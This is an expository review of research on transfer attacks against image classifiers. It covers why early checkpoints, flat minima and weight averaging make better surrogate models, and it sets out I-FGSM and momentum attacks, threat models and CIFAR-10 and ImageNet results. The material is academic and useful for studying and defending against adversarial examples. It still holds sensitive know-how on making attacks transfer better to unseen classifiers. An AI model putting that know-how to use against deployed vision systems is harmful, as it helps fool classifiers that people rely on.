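# Early stopping, loss flatness and weight averaging in surrogate models for transfer attacks

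## Transfer attacks and the surrogate's training

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has changed very slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A neural network may label a photograph of a washing machine correctly but mislabel it after every pixel shifts by a few levels out of 255, a change that a person can barely see, if at all. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

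The simplest way to find a change to an image that fools a model is to use the model's own weights, which an outsider rarely has. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the change, or perturbation, on a model they do have (the surrogate model) and then shows the perturbed image to a separately trained model whose weights they cannot see (the target model). In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and observed that an image altered to fool one network often fools others, including networks with a different architecture or with no training images in common.

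A transfer attack's success rate depends on how the attacker trained the surrogate. Copies of a network saved partway through training tend to be better surrogates than the finished network, as do networks trained to reach flat regions of the loss and sets of networks collected along the training path. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which conflict on points that experiments can check.

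### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The relevant one here is from *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) and is standard in this literature. The attacker wants the target to give any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). They don't know the target's weights or architecture, and they cannot query it with trial images. However, they can train a surrogate on the same training data as the target.

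Transfer attacks cannot query the target, which separates them from the other main family of attacks on unseen models. Those attacks adjust an image by trial and error, using the target's outputs. They generally need several thousand queries, or many hundreds at best, according to Gubri's (2023) doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*. That is impractical when the target's owner limits access, or when each trial means printing an image and holding it up to a camera. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing a transfer attack as one where the attacker feeds the finished image straight to the target without optimising against it.

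The ban on querying the target also applies to choosing a checkpoint. Anyone who tries fifty saved copies of a surrogate against the target and reports the best one has, in effect, queried the target. Gubri and colleagues avoid this by choosing their checkpoint on separate images and a separate set of target models.

The assumption that surrogate and target share training data favors the attacker. Owners of commercial classifiers seldom publish their training sets, and a surrogate trained on other images may resemble the target less. Most of the evidence nevertheless comes from experiments in which both models are trained on the same public dataset, either CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) or ImageNet (about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes).

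Researchers score an attack by its transfer success rate. For $N$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, perturbations $\delta_i$ and a target model $f_t$,

$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f_t(x_i+\delta_i)\neq y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The $N$ images must all be ones that the target classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise the attacker gets credit for mistakes that the target would have made anyway. With ten targets, Gubri and colleagues draw 1,000 images that all ten classify correctly.

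Each perturbation must also stay within a budget, $\epsilon$, the largest change that the attacker may make to any single pixel value. Many ImageNet papers allow 16/255, but Gubri considers this large enough to be visible and prefers 4/255. Some papers do not report a success rate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, reports the target's accuracy on the perturbed images, where a lower number means a stronger attack. Percentages from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and comparisons between surrogates within one experiment are more reliable.

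### The iterative gradient-sign attack

Nearly all of the experiments use the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it as the basic iterative method (BIM), and many later papers call it I-FGSM, for iterative fast gradient sign method. It starts from the clean image, $x_0=x$, and repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t),y)\right)\right\}.$$

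Here $f_s$ is the surrogate and $L$ is its loss, which grows as the surrogate gives less probability to the true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack uses only the sign of each entry and moves each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The clipping function then keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original and within the range from 0 to 255.

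Gubri and colleagues set the budget to 4 levels out of 255 and each step to a tenth of that, 0.4. Suppose one value in the image is 120 and its gradient is +0.00002 per level. The step raises it to 120.4. A second value, 87, has a gradient of −0.0000004 and drops to 86.6. The second gradient is one-fiftieth the size of the first, but both values move by 0.4 because the step uses only the gradient's sign. If the first value keeps rising, it reaches 124 after ten steps. An eleventh step would take it to 124.4, but the clipping function would return it to 124.

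These small changes add up because the attack makes so many of them at once. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient's average magnitude is 0.00001 per level, one step of 0.4 levels raises the loss by roughly 150,528 × 0.00001 × 0.4, or about 0.6. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, so this increase multiplies that probability by about 0.55. The attack takes fifty steps in this setting. Ten are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and the other forty let values move back when their gradient changes sign.

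The update doesn't use the target model, so the attacker relies on a direction that raises the surrogate's loss also raising the target's. With an ordinary surrogate, this often fails. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran I-FGSM on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with a budget of 16/255. The perturbed images fooled that network 99.6% of the time, but the rates were lower on other models: 36.5% on VGG-16 (an older convolutional network), 17.7% on Inception-v3 and 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different design.

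In the same benchmark, FGSM, an older attack that takes a single full-size step, fooled the ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but did better than I-FGSM on VGG-16 (54.6%) and Inception-v3 (32.8%). I-FGSM's ten steps seem to fit the perturbation too closely to the surrogate. Part of the explanation may also be that FGSM changes almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while I-FGSM need not. The ranking does not always hold, since Gubri found I-FGSM better in preliminary experiments. Still, success against the surrogate is a poor guide to success against other models.

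### Epochs, checkpoints and the learning rate

Training a network means adjusting its weights $w$, often millions of numbers, until the loss on the training images is low. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a small random batch of images, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way against it:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla_w L(w).$$

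An epoch is one pass through all the training images. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, an epoch is 391 weight updates. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, commonly at the end of an epoch.

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the weights. Large steps make fast progress early on but keep overshooting later, so a common approach is step decay, which lowers the rate in sudden drops. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues train for 150 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 50 and 100. The same gradient therefore moves the weights a hundred times less in the last third of training than in the first. On ImageNet, they train for 90 epochs and divide the rate at epochs 30 and 60. Much of the change in transfer occurs just after a drop.

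Early stopping usually means ending training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving. In work on transfer attacks, it means using a checkpoint from before the end of training as the surrogate because attacks crafted on it transfer better, regardless of its accuracy.

For years, very few researchers looked for such a checkpoint. Gubri surveyed the field and found many papers on improving the attack itself, for instance by randomly resizing the image between steps or adding momentum to the updates, but only a handful on training the surrogate. The rest used a network trained to completion for accuracy, as is standard.

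Researchers must have used fully trained surrogates partly because training takes so much computation. By Gubri's count, 130 epochs on ImageNet take about 167 million forward and backward passes through the network, while attacking one image takes between 5 and 50. Fully trained networks can be downloaded for free, which is mostly not true of half-trained ones. The choice also rested on an assumption that checkpoints from the middle of training later contradicted. The target is itself a fully trained network, trained for accuracy, so a surrogate trained the same way seemed likely to resemble it most closely, and accuracy was the obvious measure of how well a surrogate had learned the task.

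### Weight-space sharpness

Several of the explanations depend on the shape of the loss around the weights where training ends. The training loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. Some low points lie in narrow pits, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, while others lie on broad valley floors. Weight-space sharpness measures how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from where training ended, and researchers quantify it in three ways.

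Two of the measures come from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $H_{ij}=\partial^2 L/\partial w_i\,\partial w_j$, which describes how the loss curves in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)=\sum_i\lambda_i$, is proportional to the average curvature over all directions.

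The third measure needs no derivatives. It asks how much the loss can rise if the weights move by a distance of at most $\rho$ in the worst direction:

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}L(w+v)-L(w).$$

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method that minimizes the first term of this expression, the worst loss within the radius.

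At a smooth minimum of the loss, the measures are closely related. For a small radius $\rho$, the worst rise is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$, and the average rise over random directions is about $\tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)/m$ for a network with $m$ weights. They can still rank two networks differently. For example, one network with ten weights might have a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in the other nine, while another has a curvature of 10 in all ten directions. Both have a trace of 100, so their average rise is the same, but at a radius of 0.1 the worst rise is 0.5 for the first and 0.05 for the second.

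The Hessian of a real network is too large to write out, because it has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. Gubri and colleagues use *PyHessian*, software by Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), which instead multiplies the Hessian by vectors. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Repeated multiplication turns a random vector towards the most sharply curved direction, which gives $\lambda_{\max}$. Averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over random vectors $v$ estimates the trace. Yao and colleagues warn that with millions of weights the top eigenvalues may not represent the landscape as a whole, which is a good reason to report the trace as well.

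Weight-space sharpness is easy to confuse with input smoothness. Sharpness describes how the loss changes when the weights change and the images stay fixed. Input smoothness describes how little the loss gradient changes when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. An attack changes the image, and researchers disagree about whether flatness in the weights has any bearing on the effect of that change.

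### Robust and non-robust features

Another explanation concerns the features the network has learned. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They scale each feature to mean zero and variance one and, for simplicity, consider two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$.

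A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\ge\beta\quad\text{for some }\beta>0.$$

(They write $\rho$ for this threshold, the letter that work on sharpness uses for its radius.) A feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary has done its worst within an allowed set $\Delta(x)$ of perturbations:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

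A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails the second test for every $\gamma\ge0$. Suppose a feature has an average correlation of 0.5 with the label. If the worst allowed perturbation lowers the correlation to 0.3, the feature is robust. If it lowers the correlation to −0.2, the feature points to the wrong class and is non-robust. Robustness depends on the perturbation budget, so a feature that is robust to changes of 1/255 may fail at 8/255.

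Standard training does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, since both lower the loss. To show that non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. A network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. They concluded that adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features from the same kind of data.

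They also conceded that adversarial examples may arise in other ways, a possibility that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examine in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They call an example an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot of one particular set of weights and no feature of the data. To study these bugs, they deliberately constructed examples that failed to fool identically trained copies of the network. When they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, about 86% of these images went back to their correct label, while examples from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. There is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, as Crawford and colleagues acknowledge, but the difference matters to an attacker because a perturbation that relies on a bug will mostly fail to fool any other network.

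### Four explanations

Each of the four accounts of why the surrogate's training matters makes at least one prediction that an experiment could contradict.

- Brittle features come late. On this view networks learn mostly robust features first and add non-robust ones towards the end, which makes the finished network a worse surrogate. If so, a surrogate trained on data with almost nothing but non-robust features should transfer better the longer it trains, and stopping it early should not help.
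- Flat minima transfer. Late in training, SGD settles into sharp pits in the loss landscape, where what the network has learned is too specific to that one network. Training methods that keep the weights in flat regions should then produce good surrogates even when they run to the last epoch.
- The attacker does not know the target's weights and should cover many plausible ones. Gubri treats those weights as a random draw from everything that training could have produced. An attack on many sampled sets of weights should therefore beat an attack on any single one of them, and more varied samples should help more.
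- Input smoothness and gradient agreement decide the matter together. A perturbation transfers when the surrogate's gradient changes little as the image moves and also points in nearly the same direction as the target's (researchers measure this gradient similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two). Two surrogates that match on both counts should transfer equally well, however different their training and however sharp their minima.

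## The gain from using an early checkpoint

All four explanations start from the observation that a network is usually a better surrogate about one third or two thirds of the way through training than at the end, even though it classifies images less accurately at that stage. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, documented this by saving each surrogate after every epoch and running attacks on copies from throughout training.

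They call a network fully trained at the epoch where its loss on held-out validation images is lowest, given its architecture, starting weights and training procedure. An undertrained network has a higher validation loss and has had fewer training steps. The second condition excludes overfitted networks, whose validation loss has started to rise again from too much training. Early stopping in the usual sense would pick the fully trained network, which in these experiments came between epochs 80 and 89 of 90.

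The surrogates used five architectures: ResNet18, SENet18, GoogLeNet, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-10, four of the five targets were networks that Huang and colleagues had released with an earlier transfer attack. These had been trained for 350 epochs on a different learning-rate schedule. Miller and Vosoughi trained the fifth, a MobileNetV2, in the same way. The perturbation budget was 0.05 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 13/255. Their main attack was MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM. Each step follows a running sum of the gradients so far, with older gradients counting for less.

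### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A separately trained ResNet18 classified 94.77% of the clean images correctly. The momentum attack with a ResNet18 surrogate reduced that accuracy to 2.23% when it used the surrogate's best intermediate epoch and to 15.63% when it used the fully trained surrogate, relative drops of about 97.6% and 83.5%. The table gives each CIFAR-10 target's accuracy (%) under three attacks. The third is ILA, Huang and colleagues' method for strengthening a finished perturbation's effect on one of the surrogate's intermediate layers.

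| Target | Momentum, early | Momentum, finished | I-FGSM, early | I-FGSM, finished | ILA with momentum, early | ILA with momentum, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 2.23 | 15.63 | 2.20 | 22.40 | 2.41 | 10.39 |
| SENet18 | 2.23 | 16.00 | 2.79 | 24.43 | 2.69 | 10.87 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.74 | 18.76 | 2.79 | 22.36 | 2.82 | 11.99 |
| GoogLeNet | 5.62 | 26.64 | 5.61 | 35.42 | 6.35 | 17.09 |
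| DenseNet121 | 2.24 | 15.87 | 2.13 | 21.60 | 2.57 | 10.29 |

Changing the surrogate helped more than changing the attack. ILA was the strongest known query-free transfer attack at the time, and it clearly beats plain I-FGSM on a fully trained surrogate. But plain I-FGSM on an early surrogate beats ILA on a fully trained one by 8 to 11 points, and the choice between these three attacks hardly matters with an early surrogate.

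Miller and Vosoughi chose the best intermediate epoch after seeing how every epoch did against the targets, which slightly overstates the advantage of early surrogates. The bias is probably small, because many neighbouring epochs do almost as well. To see how transfer varies with training, they trained two ResNet18 networks separately and used I-FGSM to attack every third epoch of one from every third epoch of the other, about 900 pairs in all. Surrogates from about epoch 20 to epoch 40 transferred well to almost every epoch of the target, and better than later surrogates did, so surrogates did not generally work best against targets at the same stage of training. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that a surrogate should resemble its target as closely as possible, since a finished target is more vulnerable to a half-trained surrogate than to a finished one.

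Miller and Vosoughi tested whether their finished surrogates were unusually poor, perhaps from overtraining, by using Huang and colleagues' released networks as surrogates instead. Under the momentum attack, SENet18's accuracy was 17.90% with the released ResNet18 as surrogate and 16.00% with Miller and Vosoughi's own finished ResNet18, so the released network was slightly worse for the attacker. The gain from an early checkpoint also appeared at batch sizes from 32 to 512 and at several starting learning rates, although the best epoch varied between two windows, 30 to 35 and 60 to 65. Both windows begin when the learning rate drops, which matters for the flat-minima explanation.

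On ImageNet the gains were smaller, but they still appeared when the surrogate and target had different architectures. The gain was largest with a DenseNet121 surrogate, whose attacks reduced a ResNet18 target's accuracy to 5.31% with an early checkpoint and 17.08% with the final one. The gain was smaller when a ResNet18 surrogate attacked GoogLeNet (18.33% target accuracy against 24.14%).

Researchers had tended to treat a finished surrogate with the target's own architecture and training procedure as the worst case for a transfer attack. On ImageNet, however, attacks from a finished SENet18 surrogate reduced a separately trained SENet18 to 5.63% accuracy, while attacks from an undertrained ResNet18 reduced it to 2.33%. A defence tested only against finished surrogates may therefore look safer than it is.

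### Gradient similarity and loss curvature

According to Miller and Vosoughi, the gain occurs because the early network's gradients are more similar to those of other networks and its loss is less curved. They measured both properties at each epoch.

For the first, they took $n$ clean test images and computed the loss gradient with respect to each image on the surrogate, $g_s^i$, and on the target, $g_t^i$. Gradient similarity is the average cosine between the two:

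$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_s^i\cdot g_t^i}{\|g_s^i\|_2\,\|g_t^i\|_2}.$$

Higher similarity was correlated with lower target accuracy after the attack for all 25 pairs of surrogate and target architectures, with coefficients between −0.53 and −0.99. But similarity explains the rise in transfer better than the fall, because it jumps after epoch 30, just as transfer improves, and then in many cases barely declines while transfer gets worse.

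Curvature might explain the fall. Miller and Vosoughi estimated it by moving test images a short distance and measuring how much the loss gradient changed. Low curvature here means that the loss is smooth with respect to the input, which is different from being flat with respect to the weights. In four of the five architectures, curvature reached a local minimum at the epoch that transferred best, and in all five it was lower at that epoch than at the end of training.

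They also tested whether the curvature estimate is relevant to attacks. An iterative attack can get stuck at a local maximum of the surrogate's loss, where the image strongly fools the surrogate but has little effect on other networks. Momentum helps the attack move past such points. If high curvature means more of these maxima, momentum should help more on highly curved surrogates. The results matched this prediction, with an average correlation of 0.86 between curvature and the advantage of momentum. The ResNet18 results are also consistent with it. Momentum lowers the ResNet18 target's accuracy from 22.40% to 15.63% when the surrogate is fully trained, but makes almost no difference (2.20% and 2.23%) when the surrogate is an early checkpoint.

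Finally, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the target's accuracy after the attack from gradient similarity, its square, curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture. It accounts for 68% of the variance, and similarity and curvature are both highly significant. Their significance is probably somewhat overstated, because neighbouring checkpoints of one training run are nearly the same network and so are not independent observations. The learning rate is also a confound, since a drop in it changes similarity, curvature and probably much else within an epoch or two. The regression shows that both quantities track transfer during training, but not that either causes it.

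### Replications

Other researchers have found the same basic pattern. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) attacked five unseen models using checkpoints from successive epochs of a ResNet18. Success rose sharply in the first epochs and then declined gradually. They attributed the decline to brittle features that the network learns late.

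Gubri and colleagues ran a more demanding version with a ResNet-50 surrogate, ten targets per dataset and a perturbation budget of 4/255, less than a third of Miller and Vosoughi's. On CIFAR-10, where they trained the surrogate three times, the best epoch for transfer fell between 51 and 55 of 150 for each of the ten targets, which included VGG networks and ConvMixer, whose design is quite unlike a ResNet's. On ImageNet it was epoch 31 or 35 of 90 for some targets and 62 or 67 for others. Test accuracy kept rising at the end of training while transfer fell, so overfitting in the usual sense, where test accuracy falls, cannot fully explain the decline in transfer.

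On CIFAR-10, the gain varied a lot with the target. At 4/255, early stopping raised success against another ResNet-50 from 81.2% to 87.8%, and against VGG19 from 26.3% to 44.3%. Part of the difference is that the attack already fooled the ResNet-50 most of the time, so there was less room to improve. Still, early stopping clearly also helped against targets that don't resemble the surrogate.

Two papers from 2025 add support from different set-ups. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, the attacker trains a ResNet-18 surrogate on synthetic images from an off-the-shelf image generator. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with checkpoints saved every five epochs, attack success rose rapidly up to epoch 5 and then fell slowly, while test accuracy kept improving. The researchers recommend early stopping to anyone who mainly wants a successful attack. The curve has the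 same shape as in the other studies, but the peak comes far earlier. The synthetic images may have shifted the peak, and its exact position is uncertain because the checkpoints are five epochs apart.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, attacked many checkpoints at once by averaging their gradients. They ranked the checkpoints of an ImageNet ResNet-18 by the gap between training and validation accuracy, their measure of overfitting. The attack succeeded more often as they added the checkpoints with the smallest gaps, but less often when they added the most overfitted ones, even though adding models to a joint attack normally helps.

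One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared 40 checkpoints from a single ResNet-18 run with 40 finished networks of four different architectures. Attacks had an average success rate of 99.9% with the checkpoints and 98.2% with the finished networks. Both rates are close to the maximum, partly because the perturbation budget was a generous 16/255, so the margin is a poor measure of how much better the checkpoints are. But one training run did at least as well as forty, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that finished networks make the best surrogates. The checkpoints were always used as a set, so the experiment does not measure the gain from any single early checkpoint.

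### Surrogates and targets with little or no gain

MobileNetV2 is the clearest exception among the surrogates. On CIFAR-10, early stopping had the weakest effect on it of the five architectures. On ImageNet, its early checkpoint was slightly worse than the finished one against three of the five targets. For example, attacks from the early checkpoint left DenseNet121 with 31.50% accuracy, compared with 29.59% for attacks from the finished one.

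Miller and Vosoughi note that MobileNetV2 was also the only architecture whose curvature did not dip at intermediate epochs. This supports their explanation, since the architecture without the dip also lacked most of the gain from an early checkpoint. The gradient measurements are consistent with this. For MobileNetV2 surrogates, the correlation between gradient similarity and accuracy after the attack was between −0.95 and −0.99, much stronger than for the other four architectures (−0.53 to −0.84). Perhaps gradient similarity is nearly all that varies when curvature has no dip.

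The finished MobileNetV2 may simply not have trained long enough to become a bad surrogate. They do not discuss this possibility, but their accuracy figures suggest it. On ImageNet, the finished MobileNetV2 surrogate had 66.11% accuracy, while the ready-made MobileNetV2 used as a target had 71.88%. No other ImageNet surrogate fell short of its counterpart by even one point. MobileNetV2 also had the largest shortfall on CIFAR-10. A longer training run would test this explanation.

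The effect also depends on the optimizer. It was weaker when Miller and Vosoughi trained a ResNet18 with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Validation loss reached its lowest point at epoch 27, so the "fully trained" network was itself an early checkpoint and there were few earlier ones to choose from.

They found no effect between two ResNet18 networks that they had trained on adversarial examples until they resisted iterative attacks. The effect did appear, at least to some degree, in adversarially trained networks that had not become robust, as Vivek and colleagues had already reported in 2018. A natural reading is that robust networks never develop whatever makes finished networks poor surrogates. However, the robust networks also trained for only 45 epochs on a cyclic learning-rate schedule, so the comparison can't separate the effect of robustness from that of the schedule.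 The targets were robust too, so the experiment doesn't show how well early checkpoints of a robust surrogate would work against ordinary targets.

The two vision transformers among Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet targets, ViT-B-16 and Swin-S, are the exceptions, because success against them levels off late in training instead of falling. With perturbations of up to 4/255, adversarial images from the fully trained surrogate fooled ViT-B-16 1.8% of the time, and those from the early checkpoint 2.2%. For Swin-S, the figures were 3.3% and 2.7%. With about 1,000 test images, these differences amount to about four and six images.

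Rates this low cannot fall much, so the plateau may reflect the weakness of the attack more than any property of transformers. The early checkpoint didn't help at 8/255 either, but the rates were still below 7%. Li and colleagues used 16/255 and different transformers. Their average success rate against four transformers was 33.3% when they selected checkpoints by accuracy gap, compared with 27.8% when they selected them uniformly at random. Uniform selection can include very early checkpoints that have learned little, so some of that gain may come from leaving those out.

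### Why ImageNet gains are smaller

No one has directly tested why early stopping helps less on ImageNet, but the results at different budgets rule out one simple explanation. The table gives average success rates (%) for Gubri and colleagues' ResNet-50 surrogate, over nine targets on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Budget | Finished surrogate | Early surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 26.8 | 30.2 |
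| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 57.4 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84.4 | 96.1 |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 7.3 | 8.6 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 17.7 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 35.4 | 38.2 |

Low attack success alone does not explain why early stopping gains so little on ImageNet. The averages seem to fit that explanation, since the gain on CIFAR-10 also shrinks to about three points at 2/255, where most attacks fail, but the results for individual targets do not. At 4/255, the finished CIFAR-10 surrogate fooled VGG19 26.3% of the time, and early stopping added 18 points. The finished ImageNet surrogate fooled a WideResNet-50 27.1% of the time at the same budget, and early stopping added only 0.9 points. Even at 8/255, early stopping on ImageNet raised success against VGG19 by only 2.5 points, from 33.4% to 35.9%. Without the two transformers, the average ImageNet gain at 4/255 is still under three points.

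A better explanation may be that ImageNet surrogates lose less transferability by training to the end. After its best epoch, the CIFAR-10 surrogate trains on each image nearly a hundred more times. The ImageNet surrogate trains on each image about 24 more times after the epoch that Gubri and colleagues selected, and its dataset is more than twenty times as large. If transfer declines because the network fits details of images it has trained on repeatedly, as Li and colleagues' account implies, the decline should be milder on ImageNet. The number of weight updates can't explain a milder decline, because the ImageNet surrogate makes about three times as many after its best epoch. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same surrogate on ImageNet subsets of different sizes and comparing the transfer curves.

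The gain seems to depend on the surrogate's architecture as well as the dataset, and perhaps on how the surrogate was trained. On ImageNet, Miller and Vosoughi's DenseNet121 surrogate gained nearly 12 points against a ResNet18 target, with a budget about three times as large as 4/255 and a starting learning rate of 0.01, where Gubri and colleagues used 0.1. Their ResNet18 surrogate gained only 2.4 points against the same target, but the fully trained surrogate had already cut the target's accuracy to 4.43%, which left little room for improvement. A single average of two points therefore understates how much early stopping can help on ImageNet.

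## The case that late training adds brittle features

Late in training, a surrogate's accuracy often keeps rising while attacks crafted on it transfer less and less. One explanation is that the network first learns mostly robust features, which are stable and which separately trained networks tend to share. Once it has made most of the gains that these allow, it adds non-robust features, which help it classify images but are brittle. On this view, an attack on an early checkpoint has to change the robust features, so the same perturbation also harms other networks that rely on them. An attack on the finished network can raise the loss more easily by changing the brittle features, which the target may use differently or not at all.

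Gubri and colleagues, who reject this feature-order hypothesis, describe it as the commonly accepted explanation of early stopping. They trace it to the paper by Benz and colleagues on batch normalization, Vikram Nitin's *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Robust Features Before Non-Robust* (2021), and *Early Stop and Adversarial Training Yield Better Surrogate Model* (2021) by Chaoning Zhang, Gyusang Cho and colleagues. Benz, Zhang and Kweon co-wrote the first and third of these, so the agreement is between only two groups.

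Nitin makes a more conditional claim, that training can follow either of two pathways depending on hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher fixes in advance). On one pathway, the network learns predictive robust features first and predictive non-robust ones later. On the other, it never learns the predictive non-robust features and quickly overfits the training images. If he is right, training commonly follows the first pathway, but not always.

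### Measuring robustness apart from usefulness

Researchers usually measure a network's robustness by its robust accuracy, which is its accuracy on images perturbed to fool it. This is a poor guide to the order in which a network learns features, because robust accuracy can be low either when the network has learned very little or when it has learned a lot that is brittle. Early in training, it is low mainly because the network has learned very little.

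Benz and colleagues therefore treat a network as a set of features and separate the set's usefulness from its robustness. Usefulness is roughly the number of useful features, and they measure it by ordinary accuracy. Robustness is roughly the ratio of robust to non-robust features, whatever their number. Nobody can count features in a real network, so they use a stand-in called local input gradient similarity (LIGS):

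$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\nu}\left[\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|\,\|\nabla_x L(x+\nu,y)\|}\right].$$

LIGS is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a slightly changed copy. The change $\nu$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 for pixel values between 0 and 1, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. A LIGS near 1 means that the gradient's direction barely changes when the image changes slightly. Earlier work had linked this property to robustness, and Benz and colleagues tested the link by rewarding high LIGS during training. This raised robust accuracy by a large margin and had little effect on ordinary accuracy.

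When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way, LIGS fell as training went on, whether they changed the images with random noise or with an attack. Under adversarial training, where the network trains on adversarial examples, LIGS stayed close to 1 throughout. They conclude that a network relies more and more on non-robust features during standard training.

The conclusion depends heavily on using LIGS as a stand-in. LIGS directly measures input smoothness and gives no information about which patterns in the image the network uses. Its decline is what one would expect if input smoothness itself drives transfer, an explanation that doesn't involve features.

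### A training set that tells the features apart

Benz and colleagues' better evidence comes from a training set in which each image's robust and non-robust features belong to different classes. They took images containing mainly the robust features of one class, perturbed them to add the non-robust features of the previous class in the list, and labelled them as that previous class. For example, an image with the robust features of a car and the non-robust features of an airplane would be labelled "airplane".

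A network can learn the label "airplane" from a car's robust features or from an airplane's non-robust features. Testing the network on an ordinary photograph of a car shows which it learned, because it will classify the photograph as "airplane" in the first case and "car" in the second.

The ResNet18 followed the robust rule first. The share of its answers that matched this rule rose quickly in the first few epochs, peaked at around 80%, then dropped sharply. The share that matched the non-robust rule rose slowly and ended up higher. Starting from ordinary CIFAR-10 images instead of robust-only ones gave similar results.

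This is good evidence that networks can learn robust features first even when non-robust ones also predict the label. Benz and colleagues also claim that the network later forgets most of the robust features, but this is less certain. The network gives only one answer per image, so each answer that follows the non-robust features is one fewer that follows the robust ones. The network may still have the robust features, outweighed by the non-robust ones. The non-robust features in this set are also artificial, produced by an attack on another network, and those in natural images may be easier or harder to learn.

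### Theoretical support for the order, and its limits

Training tends to find simple functions before complicated ones. Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues found that a linear classifier can explain almost all of the improvement in the first epochs (*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, 2019). But simple features need not be robust. A linear classifier that adds up faint signals from thousands of pixels can be very brittle.

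A closer link between early learning and robustness comes from Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*. They use a known result about extremely wide networks trained with a tiny learning rate. Such a network behaves like a simpler kind of model, a kernel machine, whose matrix of similarities between training images stays fixed during training. Each eigenvector of that matrix defines one feature. With squared-error loss, the share of feature $i$'s part of the labels that the network has fitted by time $t$ is

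$$1-e^{-\eta\lambda_i t},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the feature's eigenvalue. Features with large eigenvalues therefore come first. If one feature has an eigenvalue of 100 and another has 1, the network has fitted only about 4.5% of the second by the time it has fitted 99% of the first.

Tsilivis and Kempe found that the robust features were overwhelmingly among those with the largest eigenvalues, while many useful but non-robust features had smaller eigenvalues. The features also looked much the same across architectures, at least for the seven kernels they compared on CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) later proved that the features with the largest eigenvalues are more robust.

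This setting differs greatly from how surrogates are trained in transfer experiments. Their learning rate often starts at 0.1, and Tsilivis and Kempe point out that an ordinary network's kernel changes substantially when the learning rate is large. A theory that assumes a fixed kernel and a constant, tiny learning rate also does little to explain why transfer peaks just after the learning rate drops.

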